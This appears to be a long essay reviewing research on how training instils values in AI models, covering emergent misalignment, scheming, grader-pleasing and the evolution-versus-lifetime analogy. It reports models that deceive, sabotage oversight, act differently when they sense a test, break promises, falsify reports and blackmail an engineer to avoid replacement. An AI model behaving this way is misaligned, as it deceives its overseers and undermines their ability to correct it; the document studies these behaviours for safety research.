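In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

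Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when they rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers. The only signal was a score, which could not have specified a villainous character in any detail, so they suggest that the training drew on something the model already contained.

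To find out what that was, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. Of about 2.1 million features, one did the most to control the misconduct. They named it the toxic persona because, in ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed the misconduct.

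Their explanation is similar to the two-weight network. During pretraining, a model learns to write as many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the bad examples, just as learning bad car advice does. Both changes fit the data, so training makes both, and the stronger malicious character also affects the model's answers on subjects other than cars.

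Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to bring the rate of misaligned answers down to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice brought it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice kept some of the narrow habit, and was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. In another of the team's experiments, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

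Other work supports the idea that the starting network matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) gave a model only the questions before narrow fine-tuning, and used its internal activity to partly predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, looking for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

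Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the idea on an open model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf first had the unmodified model process identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The difference was similar across four unrelated subject areas. Fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned, but none were misaligned when, throughout fine-tuning, Nadaf removed the component of activity that distinguished reckless from cautious speakers. Adding that component to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

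This is some of the best evidence that researchers can partly read and control a disposition, but it also shows how far they are from writing a value into the weights. Removing the component during training also prevented the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf then tried and failed to edit the disposition out of the weights after training in three ways. After the most precise edit, the same pattern of activity formed again. The results come from one fairly small model and differ in one respect from the original finding. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, insecure code made 1.8–5.2% of answers misaligned, while the same code presented as teaching material made 4.5–8.0% misaligned.

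### Training against covert actions

Developers can also train a model on the kind of rule they want it to follow. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried this with covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the method. The team wrote a short specification that begins by banning covert actions and strategic deception. It also requires the model to report its own violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and, if it can't comply, refuse the task and raise the problem with people. The team then trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult the specification and reason about it before acting.

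The tests used 26 sets of situations, with more than 180 environments in all, which different researchers had built with different methods and purposes. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The models often quoted the specification as they worked out what to do. These situations were unlike those in training, so a standing limit on conduct had carried over to new cases.

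The improvement was smaller in conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have finished work it hadn't done. Deception there fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns against comparing the two measurements directly because they use different methods, and it doesn't fully know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that the models can tell when they are being tested.

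The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested affected their behavior. Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being in a test and rarer when they added such passages. The training had also made the models reason about tests more often. So the models had learned to follow the rule to some extent, but had also become better at noticing a cue that makes them more likely to follow it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the thirtyfold drop comes from each change. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no rule against deception, also made the models more aware of tests.

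### Models that side with the grader

A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend behaves the same way as one whose goal is to please its grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model has learned about its grader and checking whether its behavior changes to match.

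They did this by writing thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, and fine-tuning the model on them. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred the opposite. In a second set, the preferences were reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same coding tasks. If f is a feature of the code, such as single quotation marks, their measure is

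gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't)

A large positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model could not simply copy what it had read. To check the method, the team trained some models to please a known party. For a model trained to please graders, the gap against users on one feature was 81 percentage points.

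They then applied the method to four versions of o3 that OpenAI saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When neither party was the grader, the tendency to side with one over the other changed much less. The trend was strong on two of the four main tasks and mixed on the other two, and they don't know why.

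Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can then finish its work only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

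| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more reliably than the early one when the documents described the grader as rewarding honesty, and far less reliably when they didn't. The late version already broke the promise in close to 87% of runs before it trained on any of the documents. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report. The results may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training, and Højmark and colleagues can't entirely rule out that something else in the documents favored one party. They also tested two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favor of the grader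 rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that training of this kind can't instill a norm at all. It compares a model that never deceives with one that deceives only where nobody will notice. When the grader would notice deception, both models behave honestly and earn the same reward. When the grader would miss it, the second model earns more, and the difference grows as the goal gets harder to reach honestly. Training on those rewards can therefore never favor the first model. The essay also argues that a norm should exclude some reasons altogether. An honest negotiator, for example, doesn't weigh the value of a deal against the downside of lying to get it. A penalty for lying doesn't exclude such reasons, because a large enough gain can outweigh it.

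The argument is right about what rewards alone can distinguish, and undetected deception can even earn more than honest work. In the earlier example, honest work had a head start and earned as much as faking. If honest work instead earns an average of 0.7 because some tasks are too hard to do honestly, while a convincing fake still earns 1, the average reward is 0.62. Training then pushes honest work up by 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 and faking by 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.076. Faking gains faster even though the model tries it a third as often, so a good starting point protects a model only while its graders make few mistakes.

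A model can learn norms from text as well as from rewards, before or during reinforcement learning. Several groups have tested whether learning from text makes them more durable.

### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Anthropic's researchers ran into the problem when they tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working in a company's email system learns that the company is about to replace it and finds material it could use to blackmail the engineer responsible. To reduce misconduct, Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained on about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. The rate of misconduct on the test dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the training examples were very close to the test.

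They then generated new responses with an instruction to think about ethics and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the model did the same right things but also explained why. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and a dataset almost three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

In the most efficient dataset, the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around some oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. With 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations, the model did as well on dilemmas it faced itself as it had with about 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it did better on a broader test of misconduct. The most important step in preparing the data was having a model reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the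 constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

In terms of the two-weight network, training on near-copies of the test lets a model rely on features of the scenario, while training on advice about other people's problems doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Kutasov and colleagues also found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, behaved considerably better when the AI in a scenario was called Claude than when it had another name, a cue nobody had intended. Part of its good conduct was tied to the Claude character, which the model could stop playing.

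In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the two-weight example on real models, to test whether documents that a model trains on before fine-tuning can decide what it learns from ambiguous examples. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents that explained certain cheese preferences as a taste for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences as a taste for American things. They then gave both copies identical fine-tuning on conversations that expressed the preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Afterward, the first copy favored cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the fine-tuning was identical, the difference must come from the weights each copy had before it.

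The same method reduced misconduct in dilemmas like Anthropic's. The documents explained why a model should not put its own survival above everything else, and the fine-tuning examples were simple conversations. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one open model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, left it at 48% and 14% respectively. But with enough examples, fine-tuning without the documents worked as well in one of the two models.

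Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the rules. After training on documents that only stated five rules, one model twisted its own policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to instill constraints, because it suggests that a model can learn a limit and understand what it is for.

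Training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs doesn't always make it behave better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action in a difficult situation, another copy on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good AIs usually did no better than the copy trained on bad ones, and both usually did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the three copies had about the same average score.

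The negative result is hard to reconcile with the others, but the experiments differed in ways that may matter. OpenAI's documents described what fictional AIs did, including why they rejected the alternative, and the later training contained no examples of good conduct. Li and colleagues explained a set of principles and then gave examples of following them, and neither part worked nearly as well alone. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

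Two other projects found that what models learned in training carried over to new situations. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to train models to reason about principles that developers supply in the prompt. The method reduced serious violations of principles that had not appeared in training, including some from finance and medicine, fields the training had left out. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* follows up Li and colleagues' work with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and reports that fine-tuning on conversations instilled traits that held up in unfamiliar situations.

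Reinforcement learning on good behavior can also improve a model's behavior more broadly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual training at OpenAI with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. This model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests that other people had designed, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly worse on three.

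In the most demanding experiment, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, though it still cheated often. These results suggest that good behavior, like bad behavior, can spread from a narrow area. The model from the broader experiment, whose conversations covered many fields, kept more of its good behavior on other tests than the comparison model did when both were later trained to give unsafe medical answers.

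Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tested how well the side effects of training a model toward one trait can be predicted. They trained three models toward each of 24 traits and measured the changes in the other 23. On average, the unintended changes were about a quarter as large as the intended one. Fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning toward the same trait had noticeably different side effects. The best predictor of fine-tuning's side effects was the result of the same experiment on a different model, with a correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts from descriptions of the traits had a correlation of only about 0.35, and the forecast based on how traits go together in people did about as well.

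Some side effects are worrying. Training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Training them toward deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties and rules instead of outcomes, made them more inclined to preserve themselves. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once and fine-tuned on 50 examples, so individual results may not hold up. But someone who wants a model to accept being switched off would not expect training it to follow rules to work against that, and for now, finding out requires training the model and testing it.

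## Whether a human lifetime is the better comparison

Experiments can show how training shapes current models, but people still reason about much more capable systems partly by analogy to humans. One analogy compares AI training to evolution, in which natural selection favored fitness over hundreds of thousands of years and produced a species with aims other than fitness. The other compares it to a single lifetime, in which a person's rewards and experiences produce their values. Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that we can learn far more about AI from the lifetime analogy.

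### Pope's argument

Pope starts from the fact that evolution shaped people's values only through the learning process and the reward circuits, which work together with each person's surroundings. Someone who knew all three in full could not predict the person's values any better by also studying the person's ancestors. Statisticians call this screening off. With V for the values, L for the learning process, R for the reward circuits, E for the environment and H for the history of selection, it means that

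P(V | L, R, E, H) = P(V | L, R, E)

Suppose an engineer assembled a baby cell by cell as an exact copy of one born in the usual way, and the two had the same upbringing. The born child's reward circuits would have a long evolutionary history and the copy's would be newly assembled, but we would not expect this difference to make the children want different things.

The equation is hard to dispute. People want to predict how a network's learning process, reward function and training data lead to its values, and that relationship has the same form as the one within a human life. But developers start a step earlier. They choose rewards and data to serve an intention, and want to know whether the finished model will match that intention. The equation takes the rewards and the environment as given, so developers can't use it to judge how well they chose them.

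Pope gives five reasons for preferring the comparison with a lifetime. One is that the mechanisms are more alike, since gradient descent and a brain's own learning both change the learner itself. Pope also argues that a genome has very few adjustable parts compared with a brain or a modern network, and that the number of parts strongly affects how a system learns. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a network with a trillion weights has about 300 times as many parts as the human genome has bases, but a hundredth as many as a brain has synapses.

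Pope next argues that human lifetimes provide better evidence. There are billions of people, each with a somewhat different brain and upbringing, but the human species evolved only once. A single evolutionary history is therefore a narrower sample than human minds, even if those minds occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible minds, as critics often object. Researchers can also watch people learn and run experiments on them, whereas nobody knows exactly which pressures acted on our ancestors. Pope's fifth reason is that our ancestors had no concept of fitness, so selection had next to no chance of making them value it.

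Billions of human lives provide less evidence about AI training than we might expect from their number. People grow up in very different surroundings, so their lives are good evidence about the effects of environment. But people share most of their reward circuitry, so their lives are less informative about what happens when somebody chooses the rewards, which developers also need to know. Other species may be more informative about that, because their rewards differ more from ours.

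Pope estimated that about 60% of the evidence on how training criteria relate to learned values should come from human learning, 4% from human evolution and 36% from everything else, including economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and results in machine learning. He said he had not considered the estimate very deeply. In a later note he wrote that he had since learned more about inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a network to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well, and that his weights had shifted "quite a lot" toward current results in machine learning. He gave no new figures.

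Defenders of the evolution analogy reply that selection predicts a good deal about how networks behave. A species that adapts to a narrow niche does badly outside it, much as a network that fits its training examples too closely does badly on new ones. Species lose structures they no longer use, and networks lose old skills when they train on new tasks. In a simplified model, making small random changes and keeping the better ones amounts to taking small, noisy gradient steps.

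One critic answered that these parallels are too general to be much use and that people noticed most of them after the fact. Brains, by contrast, have inspired working designs, including networks for recognizing images. The critic also argued that a mutation can produce a brain that carries out a very long chain of steps if the body can supply the energy, while training favors computations short enough to fit within a network's layers. The inner planner that evolution produced may therefore be a poor guide to what training produces. This argument is weaker for models that reason in writing, because they can pass through their layers thousands of times before they answer. Both sides accepted that detailed knowledge of networks should override either analogy.

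### What human learning is supposed to achieve

We can judge whether a learner turned out as intended only if we know what was intended. AI developers can say what they wanted. One reader of Pope's essay asked what the corresponding target is for a human, and the discussion produced no agreed answer. If human values are whatever humans learn from their surroundings, humans match them by definition, so the match is no evidence that training works.

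Another reader suggested that the target is whatever helped ancestral people reproduce, such as cooperation, sex, sweet and fatty food, and staying alive. By that standard people are fairly well aligned. But as a different commenter observed, this seems to make the target easier until the learner meets it. Evolution also had millions or billions of attempts to find targets that were both useful and learnable, with little risk that one bad attempt would cause a global catastrophe.

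The reply was that we should expect evolution to settle on values that are easy to learn. Food, love and revenge bring frequent feedback within a lifetime, unlike fitness, so the fact that people come to value them suggests that alignment is easy when the target is suitable. Yet some people care about things that bring no such feedback. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, cares about how much value the far future could lose. Developers may have an advantage in teaching a model such concerns, since they can train it on the writing in which people worked them out.

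A developer has to choose the target before training, whereas anyone who chooses it after the learning is over can report success. The closest human counterpart to a developer may therefore be parents who set out to teach a child particular values. Such parents often succeed in part, but values change noticeably from one generation to the next.

Pope himself judges people against their own reward and considers them misaligned with it. He imagines a button that would stimulate a person's reward circuits as strongly as possible but would also kill a beloved family member. Most people would not press it. They would keep acting on values they had acquired earlier, even though abandoning those values would now bring far more reward. Pope doesn't claim that the human case shows alignment to be easy.

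Pope does claim that the relationship between rewards and values is fairly straightforward. A person who grew up with dogs and loved them probably doesn't want a future without dogs, or one in which dogs suffer. Great power wouldn't make that person likely to wipe dogs out, either. Pope allows that some people would ruin themselves by recklessly altering their own minds, but he thinks that greater ability alone doesn't make someone's values unrecognizable.

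Whether the button example is encouraging depends on what the developer wants from reward. A developer who uses reward as a rough tool for teaching honesty wants a learner that stays honest even when lying would earn more reward. The refusal to press the button works like a constraint, since no amount of pleasure makes up for the killing. But if early training taught the wrong lesson, such a learner will keep that lesson too, and later rewards may not correct it.

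AI models don't reliably follow the human pattern. Højmark and colleagues found that the versions of o3 they tested sided with their grader more as reinforcement learning went on. A person who resembled that model would press the button more readily with each year of experience. By the standard of Pope's later note, a result like this should count for more than what people would do.

### A snake at school

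Another reader thought 4% was far too low a figure for evolution. The reader imagined a snake with human-level intelligence that grew up in human society, and reasoned that if evolution supplied only 4% of human values, the snake should be 96% aligned with humanity. Pope replied that the 4% is how much evolution should count as evidence about AI, not how much of our values comes from our genes. Without human reward circuits, the snake would probably learn to value very different things.

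The reply is correct. The snake differs from its classmates in R, so the equation predicts different values for it. But the example does undermine one hope drawn from the lifetime comparison, that raising an AI among people would be enough, because children start life with suitable rewards and developers have to supply an AI's.

A language model has one advantage over the snake, because pretraining lets it express human values without anything like human rewards. But those values include the values of people nobody wants it to resemble, so later training has to select among them.

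### What twin studies add

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022) made a different objection to the lifetime account. He argued that Pope and Alex Turner had revived the idea of the mind as a blank slate, with people starting from a few crude innate rewards and learning everything else from experience. He countered with evidence that genes influence even abstract political, religious and moral values.

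Heritability is the share of the differences among people that goes with differences in their genes:

heritability = variance from genetic differences ÷ total variance

One way to estimate heritability is to compare twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people, so a simple estimate is twice the difference between the two groups' correlations. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on some attitude and fraternal twins at 0.25, heritability is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5. In that example, genes account for all of the resemblance between twins, and their shared home accounts for none.

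Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 0.49, and the home that siblings shared typically made a negligible difference. Political values are about 40% heritable. Miller also lists a sense of justice, self-control and attitudes toward dishonesty as heritable, which suggests that genes affect how strongly people hold to constraints. Heritability also tends to rise as people grow up, whereas Miller argues that it should fall if genes only set up the rewards before birth and experience then took over.

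A critic who commented on Miller's essay thinks that human values are largely genetic, but denies that heritability can show this, because it describes differences within the group studied. If everyone in a country learned as a child that lending at interest is wrong, the small remaining differences of opinion could be strongly heritable even though the belief itself came entirely from the culture.

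Steven Byrnes accepts the twin studies and explains the rise in heritability with age through rewards. A girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing to her won't be an authoritarian child if she has a sheltered childhood and never hears the arguments. By adulthood she will have met more people and read more, and will probably have found ideas that suit her. People with similar rewards therefore drift toward similar lives. Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in any given trait, including values. Genetic differences in R produce differences in V, so moderate heritability is compatible with the screening-off claim.

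Miller also rejected the argument that a genome cannot attach fear to a learned concept of death. He thought the same logic would imply that genes cannot build spines or hearts, since they have no access to the finished organs. Pope answered that he was describing a constraint on how inherited circuits could work, and that such circuits clearly do influence values somehow. A concept may not form in a predictable place as a heart does, so the comparison doesn't remove the problem of information inaccessibility. The twin studies don't address the problem either, because they measure genetic influence without showing how genes exert it.

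Parents differ greatly in what they teach, but twin studies find little trace of those differences in their grown children. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to raise a well-behaved AI as parents raise a child. Still, parents have far less control than developers. Byrnes points out that parents cannot operate a child's reward circuits or read the child's thoughts, and that better access to both would make it easier to instill particular values. Developers can set a model's rewards exactly, though they can read its thoughts only in part.

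### Ev and the ice cream

Byrnes agrees that a lifetime is the better comparison, but he uses it to challenge optimists. In place of natural selection, he imagines a designer called Ev who lives on the African savannah 100,000 years ago and wants to build humans with high fitness. Ev gives them a powerful learning algorithm and thinks carefully about their innate rewards. She doesn't want them to get hurt, so she installs injury detectors and makes pain unpleasant. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts sweetness detectors on the tongue and makes their signals rewarding, especially when the humans are hungry. She tests the design on the savannah, adjusts it, and leaves the humans alone for 100,000 years.

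Ev would find modern people strange. They eat ice cream and drink cola, and they satisfy the drive to explore that she gave them by playing video games indoors. Some avoid walking under ladders or care intensely about the position of Jupiter. Others dislike the hunger or attention span she gave them and take drugs to change it. Each of these outcomes makes sense in hindsight, but Ev could not have predicted them in detail. Byrnes expects developers to be in the same position if they carefully design an AI's rewards and then let it act on its own, particularly if it can invent new technology.

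An opponent of the evolution analogy had objected to the ice cream example in particular. People like ice cream because they eat it and it is rewarding, so the learning went as it should. Others in that debate agreed, but added that this moves the fault into the reward. Ev's story contains two separate gaps:

| Gap | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Between the designer's purpose and the reward | Sweetness rewards cola as well as fruit | A grader rewards convincing fakes as well as honest work |
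| Between the reward and the learner's values | Most people would not press Pope's button | A model keeps an early habit that reward no longer favors |

The story also separates the genomic bottleneck from another problem that the evolution analogy mixes with it. Ev understands her design in full and can make it as long as she likes, so the bottleneck doesn't limit her. She is still surprised, because she chose the rewards for one world and her humans built another. A longer design could help only if she used the extra room to reward something closer to what she wanted, and she would need to know how to detect it.

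Ev also has two handicaps that developers can avoid. She chooses the rewards but not the experiences, while developers choose a model's training data and can include situations they expect it to encounter. She also goes away, whereas a designer who came back every year could have noticed the first cola and changed the taste system. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a 2025 review of the debate over whether AI abilities will suddenly outrun alignment, Byrnes finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in this improved analogy.

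### What stands in for a lifetime

Byrnes's story relies on his 2021 mapping, in which the genome is the training code. Others have drawn the lines differently.

| Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of a lifetime | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers writing the training code | A training run | Rewards and data together shape values, as they do in people |
| Pretraining | Later training | Results depend heavily on the starting network |
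| The whole field of AI research | A training run | Designers' intentions get lost in two places, as they did for Ev |
| All of training | One conversation or task | Surprises come from what the model works out while in use |

In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Patel that pretraining is "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning can work. A zebra runs minutes after birth, so evolution evidently supplies a great deal before learning begins. Patel objected that evolution had to pass everything through the genome, while a model's weights are the working network itself. Evolution therefore seems more like finding a learning algorithm than supplying knowledge.

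Karpathy accepted much of this, and said pretraining does two separate things. It fills the network with knowledge, and it builds circuits that can learn from whatever text the network is given. He would like to keep the circuits and remove much of the knowledge. For instilling values, though, the knowledge is an advantage, since it includes the concepts that ancestral humans lacked.

If pretraining resembles evolution, a model's dispositions should depend strongly on where later training starts, and the experiments on emergent misalignment support this. The mapping is less useful for reinforcement learning. Karpathy thinks people learn mostly physical skills by reinforcement and hardly use it for thinking. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because assuming people do learn to think by reinforcement helps him predict others and himself better.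 If Karpathy is right, a human life is weak evidence about reasoning models, which learn a good part of their problem-solving from reward.

In another interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Ilya Sutskever saw some resemblance between pretraining and both a person's first 15 years and 3 billion years of evolution, but no true human counterpart. He said that 15-year-olds have seen a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data and know much less, yet seem to understand what they do know more deeply.

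Sutskever also described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. He could talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this to suggest that evolution built in something like a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. He thinks emotions still guide us fairly well in a changed world because they are simple, though hunger misleads people surrounded by food. On this view, part of what guides a person's decisions comes from the genome, and pretraining may or may not supply a substitute.

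If the whole research field plays the role of evolution, its many attempts correspond to generations. Labs copy methods that work and drop those that don't, so some selection occurs even though each engineer designs deliberately. In a debate over this comparison, one side argued that developers' goals give far denser feedback than fitness did. The other estimated that a model takes about five months to develop, while a person takes about 50 years to have grandchildren, a difference of roughly a hundredfold. An AI can also do a human lifetime's worth of thinking in those five months, so its designers may correct it less often, relative to how much it thinks, than one would expect from the development time alone. The first side answered that selection takes thousands of years to change a noticeable trait, which would make the difference far larger.

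In the remaining mapping, training corresponds to ancestral history and a lifetime to the model reading and responding to one prompt. Models can learn from their context window, the text they can take into account at once, without changing their weights. Patel compared what a model stores in its weights with the temporary memory it builds as it reads, using Llama 3, an open model with 70 billion weights trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The weights hold about 0.07 bits per training token. The temporary memory takes up about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy likened the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the context to working memory.

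Under this mapping, a model starts with facts, rewards and ways of thinking mixed together in its weights, whereas people inherit rewards and learn facts during life. A commenter who favors the mapping thinks this mixture probably makes alignment harder. Mixing them also makes each one harder to examine separately.

### Agents that keep learning

The longer a model works and the more it remembers, the more its period of use resembles a life. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes says the evolution analogy would plausibly hold if training produced a model that starts out knowing a great deal and can keep extending its knowledge without limit. The model would have to do this with no further training, by methods its programmers don't understand. He thought in 2021 that GPT-3, an early large language model, met part of this condition, but he doubted that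 developers would ever meet all of it.

One of his reasons was that training a model to learn conflicts with training it to know things already. A model scored on questions about a biology textbook can succeed by learning from the textbook during the task or by already knowing its contents, and the more it knows, the less it needs to learn. Human evolution avoided this conflict because a genome has no room for the contents of textbooks. Byrnes also thought it wasteful to solve the same problem twice, once with a training algorithm that builds knowledge and again inside the trained model. He expected developers to leave the training algorithm running while the system was in use, which is how people learn. In his view, a person without such constant updating would be like an amnesiac.

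Karpathy complained in October 2025 that agents (models that carry out long tasks) still couldn't remember what they were told. There are two ways to give them memory, and the better human comparison depends on which one the developers choose.

The evolution mapping fits fairly well when an agent's weights are fixed but it keeps notes and reads them later, since training has ended and the agent's knowledge continues to grow. Its dispositions stay as training left them, but the notes can change which of them matter. For example, an agent might resemble the network that learned to rely partly on a rule and partly on a cue that somebody was checking. If that agent writes down that nobody reads a certain log, the cue is gone and only the rule still guides it. A short test without any notes would not reveal this.

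Alternatively, the agent's weights may keep changing as it works. Byrnes prefers this case, and a human lifetime is the closer comparison for it. Developers can keep teaching the agent, but each update can also weaken a constraint it learned earlier, and whatever scores its daily work becomes part of its training. Similarly, an honest new employee might become less honest if their bonus depends on figures that nobody audits.

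*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* offers a way to compare these cases without choosing an analogy. It defines slack as the room a learner has before an outside process corrects it. Evolution left enormous slack, since a brain learned for a whole lifetime and selection depended on little more than whether its owner reproduced. Ev's absence is also slack. Fine-tuning that scores every answer leaves very little, and an AI that rewrote its own training process would have a great deal.

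Pope believes that AI training lacks the kind of slack evolution had. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a shorter account of his 2023 argument, attributes the explosive growth of human abilities to causes specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learned was lost when it died, until human culture allowed knowledge to accumulate across generations. AI training is more like one continuous life, so there is no wasted learning that a sudden invention could put to use. But agents that can leave notes for one another have something like a culture, and it can grow between training runs. A reader of the essay on slack raised a similar possibility, in which AIs trained separately begin to share memories.

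Low slack helps only if someone uses it to make corrections. One commenter doubted that the essay could settle the argument, because Yudkowsky and Soares would still ask whether people could and would make those corrections in time. The essay suggests an experiment that would train one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then compare how well each one's good behavior carries over to a new situation.

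## How much weight evolution's failure should carry

Evolution failed to make people want fitness above all else. How strongly this suggests that AI training will go wrong depends on how much we would have expected evolution to succeed if training generally worked. In the same way, if a student fails a mathematics exam printed in a language she can't read, we learn almost nothing about her mathematics, because she would have failed whether or not she knew any.

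### An example with numbers

Take two hypotheses about processes that shape an agent from outside, as selection and gradient descent both do. On the reliable hypothesis, such a process usually produces an agent that wants what the process selects for. On the unreliable hypothesis, it usually doesn't. Suppose selection would have failed with probability 0.3 if the reliable hypothesis is true and 0.9 if the unreliable one is. Someone who starts at even odds and then learns that selection failed should give the unreliable hypothesis a probability of

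0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

Now add an 80% chance that no genome could have produced people who want fitness above all else, whichever hypothesis is true. The original figures matter only in the remaining 20% of cases:

failure if reliable: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86

failure if unreliable: 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98

Failure is now likely on both hypotheses, so learning of it moves the unreliable one only from 50% to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.86), or about 53%. These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how sure we are that the genome could not have succeeded:

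| Chance that no genome could have succeeded | Failure if reliable | Failure if unreliable | Unreliable hypothesis after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.95 | 59% |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.98 | 53% |
| 95% | 0.965 | 0.995 | 51% |

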